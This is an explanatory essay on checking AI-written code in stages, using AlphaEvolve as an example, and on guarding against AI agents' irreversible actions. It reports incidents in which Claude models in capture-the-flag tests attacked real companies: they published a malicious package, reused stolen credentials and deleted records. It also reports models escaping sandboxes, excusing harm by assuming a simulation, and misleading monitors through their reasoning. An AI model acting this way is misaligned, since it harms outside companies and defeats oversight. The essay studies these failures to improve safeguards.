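The ordering rule from factory inspection can help weigh the time engineers spend waiting for a test against the harm of finding a fault later. Suppose a test makes an engineer wait 30 minutes and catches a fault in one change out of 200. Engineers then wait an average of 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours, for each fault caught. If a later test will find the same fault and the delay adds only two hours of repair, the company should run the slow test after merging. If the fault would destroy customers' records in the meantime, 100 hours of waiting may be justified.

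Finding a fault after release is acceptable when monitoring will detect it quickly, few people will suffer before then, and the company can restore the previous state. A misplaced button on a web page meets these conditions. A fault in a device without an internet connection usually doesn't, because the maker may have to visit every customer or ask them to send the device back. The maker's position is then closer to that of a chip company, which may need a respin to fix an error found late.

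### AlphaEvolve: a ladder inside a search

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, is the most direct example of checking AI-written code in stages, as chip designs are checked. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result. Language models propose edits, the system scores each new program, and the better ones become the starting point for further edits. Users can arrange tests in order of difficulty, so that a program moves on to harder tests only if its earlier results are promising enough (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*).

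The stages matter because AlphaEvolve can spend about 100 hours of computing on one candidate and may need thousands of candidates. Fully testing 5,000 candidates at 100 hours each would take 500,000 hours. If a one-hour test removed 90% of them first, the total would fall to 55,000 hours. But an early test on a small problem may discard a program that would be excellent on a large one.

Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends three gates to customers:

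| Gate | What it checks | Effect of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Syntax, structure and obvious security violations, without running the program's main logic | The harness skips the other gates and gives a huge penalty, such as minus one trillion |
| Verification | Unit tests and other tests of function, in an isolated environment | The penalty depends on the share of tests failed |
| Evaluation | Speed, memory use or whatever the customer wants to improve | A lower score |

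Unlike a strict ladder, the verification gate gives partial credit. A program that passes 90 out of 100 tests scores better than one that passes 50, which helps guide the search toward correct programs. The penalty for failed tests has to be large, however, or a fast program that gives some wrong answers could outscore a slower, correct one. The harness also sends error messages back to the language model, so a customer needs another check outside the loop before using the winning program.

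AlphaEvolve rewrote part of the Verilog for a matrix multiplication circuit in the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's chip for AI calculations. Engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily, but AlphaEvolve found and removed unnecessary bits. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that proposed changes like this must pass "robust verification methods" to confirm that the circuit still works correctly, and that Google included this change in the design of a forthcoming TPU.

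The announcement does not name the methods. Equivalence checking suits the task because the new circuit should do exactly what the old one did. Testing alone would be risky, as a small example shows. Suppose a circuit adds nine numbers, each between 0 and 255, and stores the total in 13 bits. The largest total is 2,295, which fits in 12 bits, so removing one bit is safe. Removing another leaves 11 bits, which can hold totals only up to 2,047. That circuit gives a wrong total for about one in 418,000 random sets of inputs, so 10,000 random tests would have only about a 2% chance of exposing the fault. A solver would find it by comparing the two circuits.

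The task was unusually favourable for AI. The old circuit served as a complete specification, apart from any errors it contained, and the hardware team already had checks for comparing designs. A newly invented circuit would start with neither advantage.

By 2026, Google was using AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for TPU design. Google DeepMind's article *AlphaEvolve* (2026) quotes its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describing a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit that went into the next generation of chips. The article shows that AI-written changes can pass the staged checks used in professional chip design, but not how often, because it gives no count of proposals that failed verification.

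Google also uses programs that AlphaEvolve found. One helps assign work to machines in Google's data centres and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google DeepMind says readable code is an advantage because engineers can predict and debug its behaviour. Google Cloud quotes an engineering director at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, as saying that engineers still control the benchmark, the review and the decision to release. AlphaEvolve reduces the number of possibilities they have to explore.

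### Actions that nobody can roll back

An AI agent may act directly, such as by paying a supplier, emailing a customer or deleting a file, instead of producing a program that someone can test before using it. A bank may recover the payment and a backup may restore the file, but no one can undo the email once the customer has read it. The operator also can't test a single email by releasing it to 1% of users first, because it has only one reader.

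Simulated tools can catch some of an agent's mistakes. For example, a fake inbox that records emails without sending them would reveal a wrong address or a missing attachment. It would not reveal that the customer had paid by phone an hour earlier, or that the email would cause a dispute. C simulation is useful because a circuit's values follow from its description and its inputs. No similar program predicts how customers, banks and other companies will respond to an agent's actions.

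Software teams face a smaller version of this problem when their programs depend on other services. They can record a service's real responses and replay them in tests. Tannenbaum explains that an old recording may hide a problem that a new response would reveal, and that a strict comparison may reject a harmless change.

Those teams also keep tests away from live systems. Tannenbaum warns against letting unapproved code communicate with production services and recommends self-contained tests whose failures cannot spread. A C simulation is isolated almost automatically because it only calculates values, but testing an agent with a network connection can cause the harm the test was meant to prevent.

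### Tests that reached real companies

This happened to Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic published a first account in July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, and added a fourth incident and a deeper analysis in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

The models were taking part in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a computer to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the machines connected. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

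| Model | What it did to real systems | How it responded to signs that they were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package and entered a security company's database | Kept reasoning that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared its fictional target's name, downloaded data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
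| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic has not yet analysed this incident in the same depth |

Mythos 5 needed an email address to open an account on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. It tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then found an email provider that did not require one. PyPI's security system removed its package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed and run it. One belonged to the security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to gain further access. Removing the package did not undo the installations or that access.

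The missing stage was a check of the test environment. Before starting the model, someone could have tried to reach an outside address from inside the exercise. Anthropic agrees that carefully validating every route to the internet and monitoring the logs live would have helped, but neither was in place. Some of the first three incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar case. The two affected companies that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the attacks.

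In the review, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of test runs and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January, because it had overlooked the set of records containing it. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records and found no other case of similar severity.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but by September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model behaved almost the same way and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had originally stopped by itself, but it continued its attack in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

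Both explanations have merit. Proper isolation would have prevented these four incidents, and a more careful model would have stopped despite the faulty setup. Isolation is easier for a company to verify than a model's judgement, which is a reason to start with isolation.

Isolation has limits too. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately given it access. Some agents need the internet for their work, so their operators have to restrict individual actions as well.

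### What simulated tests can establish

Anthropic rebuilt parts of the incidents as sealed simulations and ran newer models in them. In an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the test cannot establish what they would do on a real system.

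The problem also appeared outside security work. In simulated programming tasks, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its restricted environment in 59% of runs, compared with 15% for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. The drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 is encouraging, but Mythos 5.1 could still make such attempts in other tasks.

Simulated tools may even add to the danger. Many of the tasks used to train these models involve fake websites and applications, where a harmful action has no victim. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour by reasoning that its surroundings were fake. In one episode, it used a colleague's payment card. Anthropic found no single cause for the incidents, but suspects that such training may lead models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. A sensible precaution is to judge an agent by what its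 action would do if the target were real.

### Blocking actions and asking a person

Anthropic replayed the first three incidents through several monitors to see which would have intervened. One was the classifier in "auto mode", a setting in its programming tool Claude Code, which checks each proposed action before it happens. If the classifier denies an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. After three denials in a row, Claude Code prompts the user for a decision. Another was an offline monitor, which checks records for dangerous behaviour after the event.

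| Model in the incident | Actions that auto mode would have denied | What the offline monitor would have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% of actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | The incident, but probably only because the model described the harm |

One permitted action can be enough to delete a database, so a denial rate does not measure how much harm was prevented. The outcome also depends on what the agent does after a denial. In a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after being denied, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was denied again. Anthropic believes that auto mode would have stopped both models' attacks, but would not reliably have stopped the research model's.

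The three-denial rule would bring in a person at very different times for different models. If denials occurred at random, three in a row would take about 7 actions for Mythos 5, 11 for Opus 4.7 and 3,100 for the research model. Repeated attempts at the same action would shorten the wait. The rule also requires somebody to be available to answer, and each incident run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. The replay did not measure whether a person would have made the right decision.

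The figure for the research model is probably low because auto mode's instructions tell it not to block the intended activities of a capture-the-flag exercise, and the attack looked like one. The offline monitor made a related mistake with Mythos 5. It read the model's reasoning, accepted the claim that everything was simulated, and flagged only 1% of actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Both monitors failed because they accepted the same false premise as the model they were checking, much as co-simulation fails when it reuses a faulty testbench.

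Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would create a different gap, since the research model's own account exposed the harm. Running one monitor with the reasoning and another without it would cover both cases.

Anthropic's security classifiers would have stopped all three attacks. They flagged more than 40% of the steps in each incident, and a single flag ends the session. However, they would also flag so much legitimate work in security exercises that Anthropic does not use them there, so they offer those exercises no protection.

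The release practices of large software companies suggest a workable way to check ordinary agents. Before deleting duplicate customer records, an agent could list the exact records it would delete, without changing them. A person would approve that list, and the system would refuse to delete anything else. Google Cloud similarly requires another review when someone substantially edits code after approval. The system should also check that the records have not changed since the person saw them, because a change could make the approved deletion wrong.

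A delay can make some actions easier to reverse. Deleted files can stay in a recoverable folder for a month, and an email can be held for ten minutes before it is sent. If only large payments needed a person's approval, there would be few enough requests for someone to read them properly. These measures would not have helped with the package on PyPI, which other computers began to install within the hour. For actions of that kind, the agent must not have permission in the first place.
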